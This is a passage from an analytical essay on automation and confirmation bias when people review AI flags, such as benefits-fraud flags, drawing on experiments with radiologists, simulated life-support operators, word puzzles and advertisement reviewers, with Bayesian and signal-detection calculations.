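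So these people often abandoned their own view, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept a machine only when it agrees with them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues concede that deference to the AI alone could explain why people changed their diagnoses. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. They argue that someone equally open to both kinds of evidence would have lost about as much confidence from disagreement as they gained from agreement.

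With three diagnoses to choose from, a person who weighs an AI's answer correctly can still gain more confidence when it agrees with her than she loses when it disagrees. Suppose she thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C are 20% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong answer. If it names A, her confidence in A should rise to 88% by Bayes' rule. If it names B, A falls to 35% and B rises to 54%, so she should switch to B. Her stated confidence rises by 28 points after agreement but falls by only 6 after disagreement, from 60% in A to 54% in B.

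The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than other participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them. But they may have kept their diagnosis because they had a low opinion of the AI, in which case they had no reason to lose much confidence.

### When agreement is a good reason

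One could object to calling any of this a bias, because people should trust advice more when it matches a judgment they reached independently. If two careful people count the money in a till separately and get the same total, that total is probably right. Medical ethicists have argued over what follows from this. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion on a diagnosis unless its opinion differs significantly from the physician's. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, trace that position to the idea that agreement ought to make physicians more confident. They want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the physician.

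The claims example shows how strong the objection can be. Suppose the reviewer forms a first impression without seeing the flag, and suspects 70% of irregular claims and 20% of those in order. If her errors are independent of the classifier's, she will suspect 126 of the 180 correctly flagged claims and 98 of the 490 wrongly flagged ones. She would then have good reason to trust flags that match her suspicion more, because they are right 56% of the time, compared with 12% for the others.

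Reviewers also have good reason to be wary of advice that is far from their own view. The program in the pathology experiment did badly on about half of the images, so a prediction 40 points away from an experienced pathologist's estimate was probably more likely to be one of its failures than a prediction 5 points away. The pathologists may have given distant predictions less weight for this reason, and the experiment can't distinguish that from bias.

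The objection fails when the reviewer and the classifier make the same errors, for instance because both count a recent move against a claimant. Suppose the reviewer still suspects 70% of irregular claims and 20% of all claims that are in order, but 60% of those the classifier wrongly flags.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags that match her suspicion | 126 | 126 |
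| Wrong flags that match her suspicion | 98 | 294 |
| Probability that a matching flag is right | 56% | 30% |

When the reviewer and the machine tend to make the same errors, her agreement raises the probability only from 27% to 30%. If she counts the shared evidence twice, as in the earlier example of the new address, she will think it is 56%. The 294 wrong flags that match her suspicion are false confirmations, three times as many as before. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, an office would ask for another human opinion only after a disagreement, so it would not recheck any of these flags.

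People may even prefer a machine that shares their errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate one that made different mistakes. The AI that made different mistakes would be more useful as a second opinion, because its agreement would be stronger evidence that the reviewer was right.

Agreement also loses its value as evidence if the reviewer saw the flag first and it influenced her reading, because her judgment is then not independent. Hiding the flag until she has reached a view does not fully solve this, because she may have learned from hundreds of earlier flags what a suspicious claim is supposed to look like. People can pick up an AI's bias in this way, and Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, report that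 a warning reduces the effect.

Selective adherence is the hardest behaviour to defend on these grounds. A recruiter who expects little of Turkish applicants has learned nothing about this applicant, so her agreement with a low score isn't an independent check on it. If the algorithm was trained on decisions by recruiters with the same prejudice, her expectation and the score reflect the same error.

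Other research on advice suggests that people do overvalue agreement. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' summary, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky found that people placed confidence in agreeing opinions that were redundant and discounted independent opinions that conflicted. Kappes and colleagues let participants adjust a bet on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. They took account of the partner's confidence when the partner agreed, but not when the partner disagreed. Someone who thought disagreement was less useful might reasonably react less to it, but should still react more to a confident objection than to a hesitant one.

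### Acceptance is not search

None of these experiments with machines measured which evidence people looked for. Rosbach and colleagues analysed estimates and confidence. Their participants could zoom into the images and switch on coloured dots showing which cells the program had counted. Logging those actions could have shown whether participants inspected an image less closely when the program's estimate was close to their own. Bashkirova and Krpan measured trust and acceptance, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured how far people followed a prediction. The hiring study recorded changes to scores, satisfaction with the final shortlist and whether people noticed the bias.

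Röthlingshöfer and colleagues came closest, because they timed the final decisions. People took 2.7 seconds on average after the AI agreed with them and 6.0 seconds after it contradicted them. This fits the idea that agreement stops people from thinking further, but the participants had only a short description of symptoms and could not look for more evidence.

According to Rosbach and colleagues, Mendel and colleagues found that 13% of the psychiatrists they tested looked for information to support their first diagnosis and neglected evidence against it. Those who did so were more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. The psychiatrists were working without a machine and the hypothesis was their own, so we can't tell from this result whether reviewers would search the same way to support a program's hypothesis.

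## Three ways to miss contrary evidence: not looking, not taking it in, explaining it away

A reviewer can have every document she needs and still refuse an honest request, and you can't tell from the refusal alone what went wrong. The woman who moved to a new town might have a letter in her file from her landlord, confirming that she moved in last week. The letter is contrary evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely to turn up if the flag is wrong than if it is right. Three reviewers could still decline her request. One never opens the letter. Another opens it while thinking about her next case and doesn't take it in. A third reads it carefully but decides that the landlord is probably a friend doing the woman a favour.

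Only the reviewer who explained the letter away has clearly interpreted the evidence to fit the flag. The one who never opened it may have been looking only for signs of fraud, or she may have stopped checking flags altogether. An instruction to open every document might help her, but it would not help the other two. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to find out what each reviewer opened and how they interpreted it.

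### Wrong answers with no record of the search

Most studies of wrong advice from machines record little more than people's answers. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were right, to give the system some credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

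| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are very large drops, though they include any help the correct suggestions gave. Sánchez cautions that systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The study's high error rate is less of a problem for anyone interested in flags, since nearly three in four flags are wrong in the claims example.

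The grades show the size of the effect but not how it came about. One radiologist could have copied the suggested grade after a glance at the image. Another could have studied the image until she found a shadow that seemed to justify the grade, and a third could have seen nothing suspicious but deferred to the system. It may not matter much that the advice came from a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

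*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment closer to flag review. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without a program's marks. When the program had marked something harmless, the inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Some of the false marks were on harmless variations, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. The readers almost certainly looked at the marked spots, so they probably misjudged what they saw there. But a reader who no longer calls a scan unremarkable hasn't necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm, and someone who trusts the program has some reason to be less sure when it marks something.

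Some researchers define automation bias in a way that assumes what caused the error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI, and any who searched the scan at length for evidence supporting the suggestion instead of accepting it without a search.

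### A diagnosis that the readings contradicted

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at as well as what they decided. Their 56 participants, all engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. It could develop nine possible faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When something broke, a red alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the matching repair order. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on.

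For 42 of the students, a program displayed its diagnosis along with the alarm. Unlike with a flag on a claim, there was always a real fault, and the program could only be wrong about its cause. But like a reviewer, the students had to check the program's answer against the evidence before acting on it. They could see a reading only by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and it disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could log every reading a student opened. The researchers had also worked out in advance which readings were necessary to check each diagnosis, usually two to four. Meanwhile, the students had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

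The students spent a first session of four and a half hours learning to find and manage the faults. The researchers told those with the program that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. In the experiment, the program got 18 diagnoses right in a row. Its next diagnosis was wrong, and the readings plainly contradicted it.

Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Another 14 students diagnosed the same fault without the program, and 13 got it right. So the fault wasn't particularly hard, and most of the 18 would probably have found it if the program had displayed nothing.

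According to the log, only seven of the 18 students who followed the program's mistaken diagnosis had skipped any necessary readings, which suggests that they had stopped checking. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to refute the diagnosis. Overall, the students who followed the program did not open a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than those who caught its mistake.

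Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, while those who followed the program spent no longer than before. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the program looked at the readings without taking them in, much as people can miss something in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. Noticing the contradiction and then explaining it away would presumably have taken extra time. But people can dismiss an awkward fact very quickly, so the timing doesn't prove that these students missed the contradiction.

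### Asking people what they had seen

Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 other students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the program had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that students could take part only if they had passed a 45-minute skills test.

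Only 11 of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student had opened them all and knew they contradicted the diagnosis, but followed it anyway. He could not give a clear reason, so he may not have explained the evidence away either.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 recalled all the necessary readings they had opened. This supports the idea that the students who followed the program after a full check had not been paying attention. But part of the difference would be expected anyway, because a reading is easy to remember once you notice that it contradicts the diagnosis.

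Three of the four students said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. A standard flow is what they should have seen if the program's diagnosis had been right. This may be confirmation bias, with the students expecting a standard flow and so reading a low one as standard, much as the pilots "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see. But a student who hadn't taken in the number at all might also have guessed that it was standard. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a wrong diagnosis that implied an unusual reading. If students had then reported that reading, guessing would have been a much less likely explanation.

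An earlier experiment with a similar simulation got a different result for how often people fail to look. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) gave 23 students a program that diagnosed every fault correctly except the last.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% (17 of 23) | about 20% |
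| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% (18 of 42) | 61% (11 of 18) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 13% (11 of 88) | 45% (5 of 11) |

Over the first nine faults, students in the 2008 experiment opened 60% of the relevant readings on average, while students in the later experiments opened over 90% of the necessary ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the relevant readings may include some that were useful but not essential. The 2008 students who went on to follow the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for those earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. Many of them were therefore already in the habit of checking poorly before the program made a mistake.

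Not looking seems to cause most of the errors when people check carelessly. When they open nearly everything, many of the remaining errors come from people who looked at the evidence but missed what it meant. Auditing which documents reviewers opened could have spotted about 80% of the people who went wrong in the 2008 experiment, but only 7 of the 18 who did in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

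### After the program has been wrong once

Half of the 88 students had seen the program misdiagnose the first fault. Of these 44, 2 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 (20.5%) of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. An exact test is more suitable for numbers this small, and it gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Whether the program had been right 5 or 20 times after that first mistake made no detectable difference.

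Trust in the program fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students' checking did not decline as their trust returned. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. This gap is small compared with the difference in errors, so the early mistake may also have made students read more attentively. Manzey and colleagues don't say which kinds of error the two groups made, and one group's two errors would be too few for a useful comparison.

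The kind of mistake people have seen a machine make seems to affect what they check later. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the students trained with a program that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults. When the program first missed a fault in the test that followed, 18% of these students failed to notice the fault, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the program's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and they followed the wrong one about as often. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. If reviewers behave like this, hearing about frauds that the classifier missed might make them more careful with unflagged claims but no more careful with flagged ones.

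Warning the students was much less effective than letting them see the program fail. The researchers had told all 88 to check every diagnosis, but nine still followed a wrong one the first time they encountered it. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in beginners or in experts. The second experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students made the error despite having seen the program fail.

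Reviewers may find it harder to learn from a classifier's mistakes. In the simulation, anyone who sent the wrong repair order soon found out, because the alarm stayed red. A benefits reviewer receives plenty of wrong flags, but she learns only from those she recognises herself or that someone overturns on appeal. If she refuses an honest claimant who then gives up, she will probably remember the flag as correct.

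### Whether confirmation bias played a part

Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that confirmation bias had led students to misread the evidence, or that the students had found the readings hard to understand. The students had learned the system thoroughly, and the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. This conclusion is sensible for the experiments, but it doesn't carry over easily to the review of flags.

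Only five people went wrong after a full check and then answered questions about it, all in the second experiment. One of them knew about the contradiction. If the five were a random sample of such people, the true share who know about the contradiction and go ahead could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The first experiment can't narrow this range, because nobody asked its 11 students what they had seen.

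The task also left little room for bias in interpretation. A nitrogen flow is either at its standard level or it isn't, so a student who reads the number properly can tell which. By contrast, two reviewers can read every line of a nearly empty bank statement and still disagree about what it means.

One-sided search was also difficult in this task. The students had learned which readings each check required. As the first experiment went on, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93% of the necessary ones. The necessary readings would support a right diagnosis and refute a wrong one. For example, someone who hoped to find a standard nitrogen flow had to open the flow reading, and would then see that it was low.

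The exception was the most complex faults, which had two possible diagnoses. To tell them apart, students had to adjust the controls and watch what happened. In the first experiment, students whose program carried out the whole repair once they accepted its diagnosis completed fewer of these checks than students who had to do the repair themselves. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the adjustments, so they accepted one diagnosis without the only test that could have distinguished it from the other. This is similar to the mistake of learning how common wide-mouthed pots are on Coral Island without asking about Shell Island.

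This could be one-sided search, but there are simpler explanations. Adjusting the controls takes time, and the students had other things to do. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students had lost the habit because the program made all such adjustments for them during repairs. The program's diagnoses were also correct in these cases, so skipping the tests did no harm.

### When the evidence is open to argument

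A benefits reviewer usually has no agreed list of two to four documents that will settle whether a flag is correct. The documents that might support the flag (old payslips, earlier addresses) are often different from those that might refute it, such as the landlord's letter. She could open a dozen documents, read each one attentively and remember them all without ever seeing the evidence that the claim is honest, and a log would still show a long and careful check.

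Not looking can therefore mean either a hurried check or a one-sided one. Manzey and colleagues measured how much of the necessary information people opened, which can reveal that a check was incomplete but not why. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could make supporting and contrary evidence equally accessible in each file and record which documents people open. Hurried reviewers should miss about equal amounts of each, whereas one-sided reviewers should miss more of the contrary evidence. The experimenter would also need a group who saw the same files without a flag, in case people find signs of fraud more interesting than landlords' letters.

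Ambiguous evidence is also much easier to explain away. If, for illustration, such a letter is in the file for 80% of wrongly flagged claims and 20% of correctly flagged ones, finding it should lower the probability that a flag is right from 27% to 8%. A reviewer who thinks that anyone committing fraud would get a friend to write one will give it no weight and stay at 27%.

The reviewer isn't necessarily biased, because some landlords do lie and she may know more about them than the figures show. One check is to ask what she would have thought if there had been no letter. If fraudsters and honest claimants are equally likely to have a letter, neither having one nor lacking one is evidence about fraud. But with the figures above, a missing letter should raise the probability that the flag is right to 60%. A reviewer who would have counted a missing letter against the woman can't consistently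 treat an actual letter as worthless.

Another sign of bias is that the reviewer questions only the evidence that supports the claimant. She may suspect that the landlord wrote his letter as a favour, yet accept an old address on a payslip without asking whether the employer had failed to update its records. Each judgment may look reasonable in her notes, but an experimenter could detect the double standard by giving different reviewers the same letter, some with a flag and some without, and asking how reliable they think it is.

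## How a flag can lower the amount of evidence a reviewer requires

If a flag makes a reviewer accept weaker evidence for a refusal, she can refuse more honest claimants even when she reads every document correctly and explains nothing away. Suppose she normally refuses an advance only when she finds two things the claimant can't explain, such as an employer with no record of him and a landlord who has never heard of him. With a flag on the screen, she might refuse after finding only one.

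### Separating good judgment from readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses two rates to measure this. The hit rate is the share of irregular claims that the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of claims in order that she refuses. From these come two numbers:

d' = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

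Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The reviewer's sensitivity, d', is how well she tells irregular claims from the others. Her criterion, c, is how much evidence she requires before she says yes.

In the theory, the reviewer sums up each file as a single degree of suspicion. Irregular claims form a bell curve on this scale, and claims that are in order form another, which sits lower and overlaps the first. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion is the degree of suspicion above which she refuses a claim, measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

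Suppose that without flags a reviewer refuses 80% of irregular claims and 20% of valid ones. Her sensitivity is 1.68 and her criterion is 0. With flags, the rates rise to 90% and 34%. Her sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.69, but her criterion falls to −0.43. If she sees 100 claims of each kind, she gets 156 right instead of 160, which an office would hardly notice, but she refuses 34 valid claims instead of 20.

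Accuracy stays this high only because half of these claims are irregular. In the earlier example, only 180 of the 670 flagged claims are irregular, so the same change lowers accuracy more. The table adds a stricter reviewer with the same sensitivity.

| Criterion | Irregular claims refused (of 180) | Claims in order refused (of 490) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 108 | 37 | 84% |
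| 0 | 144 | 98 | 80% |
| −0.43 | 162 | 167 | 72% |

With the lowest criterion, she is right slightly less often than someone who rejects every flag unread (73%).

A lower criterion doesn't show how she reasoned, because both formulas use only her decisions. She may knowingly accept weaker evidence, or she may require as much as before but read a nearly empty bank statement as more damning when there is a flag. Either way, she refuses more claims of both kinds. One-sided search could have the same effect, since a reviewer who looks only for oddities will find some in honest files too. But she should also lose some sensitivity, because she would miss the landlord's letter.

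### How far the criterion should fall

A reviewer can reasonably require somewhat less additional evidence when a case is flagged, because the flag is itself evidence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to model people working with a classifier, and notes that people can improve their decisions by applying different criteria depending on the classifier's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calls adjusting criteria in this way the optimal behaviour.

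If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is:

best c = ln(odds that the claim is in order) ÷ d'

Before any flag, the odds are 49 to 1 that a claim is in order, so a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.7 should use a criterion of about 2.3. After a flag, the odds fall to 490 to 180 and the best criterion is 0.6, as in the first row of the table. She should then require much less evidence to refuse the claim than she would for a random one, but still lean towards paying. If wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly paying, the criterion should be about 1.0. The calculation assumes that her reading of the file is independent of the classifier's. If the same change of address influences both, her reading adds less evidence than she thinks.

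A criterion of −0.43 would suit an office where about two flags in three were right. Precision was roughly that high in DWP's Housing Benefit pilot, but it fell to one third in use. Reviewers who learned during the pilot how much evidence to require could then have refused too many people without becoming any more careless.

Feedback can also shift people's criterion. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. People tend to miss a condition when it is rare. Some of the platform's images give feedback, and the researchers varied the share of these that were positive without changing the share among the other images. A balanced mix of positive and negative feedback images reduced misses and made the split between misses and false alarms more even. Reviewers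 in a benefits office who hear mainly about proven frauds might likewise become more willing to refuse claims, whatever the precision of the flags.

### Word puzzles with an AI that is right 70% of the time

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether a machine's recommendation lowers the criterion. They gave 290 people in Britain puzzles of 16 words each and asked them to decide whether a particular theme was present. Some words were included to mislead them. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

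One group worked alone. The other four had different kinds of help, based on answers that GPT-4 had generated beforehand. The researchers had selected these answers so that 70% were right. Three of the four groups saw a recommendation. The fourth could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but got no recommendation, so that people would keep weighing the alternatives for themselves.

| Help from the AI | Criterion compared with no help |
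|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring other answers | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who saw only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds a puzzle, and those who saw only evidence were the slowest, at 48.5. The criterion also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten among people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not among those who had no help or saw only evidence.

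As in the worked example, people made different mistakes while their accuracy stayed about the same. The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is less certain than it looks, because Benk and Miller compared each group with people who had no help, not with one another. The gap between −0.19 and −0.09 is 0.10, with a standard error of probably about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for a difference between the group without a recommendation and the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation.

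Each phase also had only ten puzzles. If five of them had the theme, a single answer would change a participant's hit rate by 20 percentage points. A participant who got all five right would have a hit rate of 100%, for which Z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores before using them. Averaging over many people helps, but an experiment this short could miss moderate differences in sensitivity.

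Participants started out very cautious, with a baseline criterion of 1.16. With a recommendation and an explanation, it was still about 0.82, so they were still reluctant to say that a theme was present. If half of the puzzles had one, the lower criterion was closer to the best value. Benk and Miller call the change a "hidden bias". It might well be harmful in a criminal investigation, but these numbers alone aren't evidence that it was a mistake.

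### Saying "present" and agreeing with the machine

In these puzzles, a hit means correctly saying that a theme is present, whether or not the AI recommended that answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead applies signal detection theory to the task of telling correct advice from incorrect advice, where a negative criterion means a tendency to accept advice. This tendency improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can reduce accuracy when the person is more accurate.

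The two measures are the same for a reviewer who sees only flagged claims, because accepting a flag always means calling the claim irregular. They differ in the experiment because the AI could also recommend "absent". Someone who tended to agree with the AI would say "present" more readily when it recommended "present" and less readily when it recommended "absent". Averaging across both cases could hide much of the effect that matters for flags, so a separate criterion for puzzles where the AI recommended "present" would be more useful here.

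The measured fall could also come from people copying some of the AI's answers while judging the rest as before. Working alone, a person with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 says "present" for 25% of the puzzles that have the theme and 5% of those that don't. If she copies the AI on one puzzle in ten, and the AI is right on 70% of each kind, the two rates rise to 30% and 7%, and her criterion falls by 0.17. If she copies it on two puzzles in ten, her criterion falls by 0.31. These falls are close to the ones in the experiment, although she never lowered her standard on any puzzle she solved herself. Her sensitivity would drop only to about 0.9, which would be hard to detect with ten puzzles.

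So automation bias could produce the same lower criterion. Benk and Miller interpret the result as a change in how much evidence people require. The faster decisions are consistent with that interpretation, but also with people copying the flag.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different criterion. To support that conclusion, they would also need to show that recommendations lowered the criterion equally for people with more and less knowledge. The participants were members of the public, so a fraud investigator's experience might still make a difference.

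### Advertisements reviewed with and without flags

Anoki, a company that uses AI to turn online product listings into 15-second video advertisements, has tested the effect of flags in its own work. The videos often get the product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers or garbling a label. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks them. Programs built on AI models flag possible problems, and reviewers accept or reject each flag and add any problems the programs missed. The program that checks the product compares each clip with the catalogue photos.

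Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 advertisements with the flags on screen. Two people then reviewed 60 of these, containing 280 scenes, with every flag hidden. One was new to the advertisements and the other had taken part in the first round two weeks earlier.

| Review of the same 60 advertisements | Scenes where the product was marked wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority of reviewers, flags shown | 58% |
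| Average of the two reviewers, flags hidden | 26% |
| New reviewer, flags hidden | 33% |
| Returning reviewer, flags shown | 57% |
| Returning reviewer, flags hidden | 19% |

The returning reviewer's results matter most, because differences between people can't explain them. This person saw the flagged version first, so any memory of the flags should have made the two results more alike. Fatigue could have widened the gap. With flags hidden, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but 12% in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But with flags visible, the reviewer had marked 61% of scenes in those first 20 advertisements, so most of the gap was there from the start.

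### Did the flags reveal defects or create agreement?

The flags may have shown reviewers real defects that they would otherwise have missed. A misplaced suitcase wheel is easy to overlook in a moving picture but hard to deny once someone points it out. The reviewers who couldn't see the flags seem to have missed a lot. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one of them, and probably both, must have been unreliable at identifying which products were wrong.

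Longer reviews did not close the gap either. A review with flags typically took 4.1 minutes. Reviews without flags that took at least that long still marked only 35% of scenes, while the majority marked 65% on the same advertisements. This fits the idea that people need somebody to point out small defects, and that looking for longer is a poor substitute.

But the same figures fit reviewers who went along with the flags. The product program flagged 68% of these scenes, so a reviewer who accepted most of its flags would mark more than half of the scenes whether or not anything was wrong. Accepting a flag took one click, which recorded the program's finding as the reviewer's own answer. Reviewers agreed with one another much more when they could see the flags, but people who all follow the same program will agree even when the program is wrong.

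The new reviewer's marks are another reason for doubt. With the flags hidden, this reviewer marked 36% of the scenes the program had flagged and about 27% of the others. The difference should have been much larger if most flags were right and the reviewer judged scenes accurately. The returning reviewer marked 26% of the flagged scenes and only about 4% of the rest, but had seen the flags two weeks earlier and may have remembered some of them.

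In signal detection theory, a flag that helps reviewers see defects raises their sensitivity, while one that only makes them more willing to agree lowers their criterion. Calculating either measure requires knowing which scenes were defective. Nobody had labelled these scenes independently, and Agarwaal and colleagues accept that they can't tell how many of the extra marks were correct. They suggest having more reviewers see advertisements both with and without flags. That would measure the effect of flags more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is right unless someone also established which scenes were defective. A more direct test would be to flag scenes that experts had found free of defects and count how many of those flags reviewers accepted.

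Reviewers didn't accept every flag, and they rejected 153 of the 187 (82%) from the program that checked for mispronounced words. On recordings that people had labelled without seeing that program's output, only 28 of its 90 flags were right, though those recordings came from an earlier narration system. A reviewer can check such a flag by listening to one word, which is easier than deciding whether a watch strap is the right shade of blue. The reviewers may also have learned that this program was usually wrong and required more evidence before accepting its flags, which could have led them to reject some correct ones.

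### Why a confirmation rate is not precision

Reviewers accepted 75% of the product program's findings. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled before the program existed, only 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 46%. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that precision rises when defects are more common, and they probably were more common in the review round, where the program flagged 70% of scenes, compared with 47% in the separate set. The gap between 75% and 46% therefore does not show that reviewers accepted many wrong flags.

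The size of this effect can be calculated. In the separate set, 29 of the 120 scenes were defective. The program caught 26 of them, or 90%, and wrongly flagged 30 of the 91 scenes without defects, or 33%. The table shows two ways the same program could have flagged 70% of scenes in the review round, assuming it still caught 90% of defects.

| | Defects more common | Program less accurate |
|---|---|---|
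| Share of scenes with a defect | 65% | 24% |
| Share of faultless scenes flagged | 33% | 64% |
| Precision | 84% | 31% |

If defects had become more common, 84% of the flags were right, and the reviewers, who accepted 75%, were slightly too strict. If the program had become less accurate on the new advertisements, 31% were right, and the reviewers accepted far too many. The true share could be anywhere between 31% and 84%.

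The 46% is also uncertain. The people who labelled the separate scenes sometimes missed subtle defects, so some of the program's flags that were counted as wrong may have been right. The researchers left out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed, and these were probably the harder ones. The 46% is a share of scenes rather than of findings, like the 75%, and one scene can have several findings.

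Even if a reviewer's confirmation rate equals the flags' precision, her review may have added nothing. Suppose that 75 of 100 flags are right and she accepts 75 at random without looking at any of them. On average, about 56 of the flags she accepts will be right and 19 wrong, and she will reject another 19 that are right.

To measure a classifier's precision, an organisation needs people to judge a sample of cases without seeing the flags. Agarwaal and colleagues scored their programs against labels made this way, because a reviewer's mark often just repeated what a program had found.

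### When accepted flags become training data

The mistake becomes more serious if an organisation uses reviewers' decisions as the correct answers for testing or training a classifier. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect on testing. They asked people to label 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about Covid, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, and others reviewed labels that a model had suggested.

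The researchers then scored GPT-4's answers against the human labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same answers scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's answers, also unchanged, scored 0.44 and 0.79.

The reviewed labels would also have led to different conclusions about the people in the conversations. People working alone labeled "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in four excerpts, while people shown GPT-4's suggestions did so in 19. Five people checked each excerpt, but a majority vote can't remove an error if the same suggestion influenced all the voters. These themes are open to interpretation, so some of the new labels may have been better than the old ones. But the higher score would have appeared whether or not they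 were better, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was right.

Errors like these can pass into the next model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which people accept wrong suggestions, developers train a new model on the results, and the new model influences later decisions. They cite earlier work that found that people checking a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people labelling alone, whose errors are more random. Random errors partly cancel out in a large set of training data, but a classifier can learn systematic errors as if they were correct.

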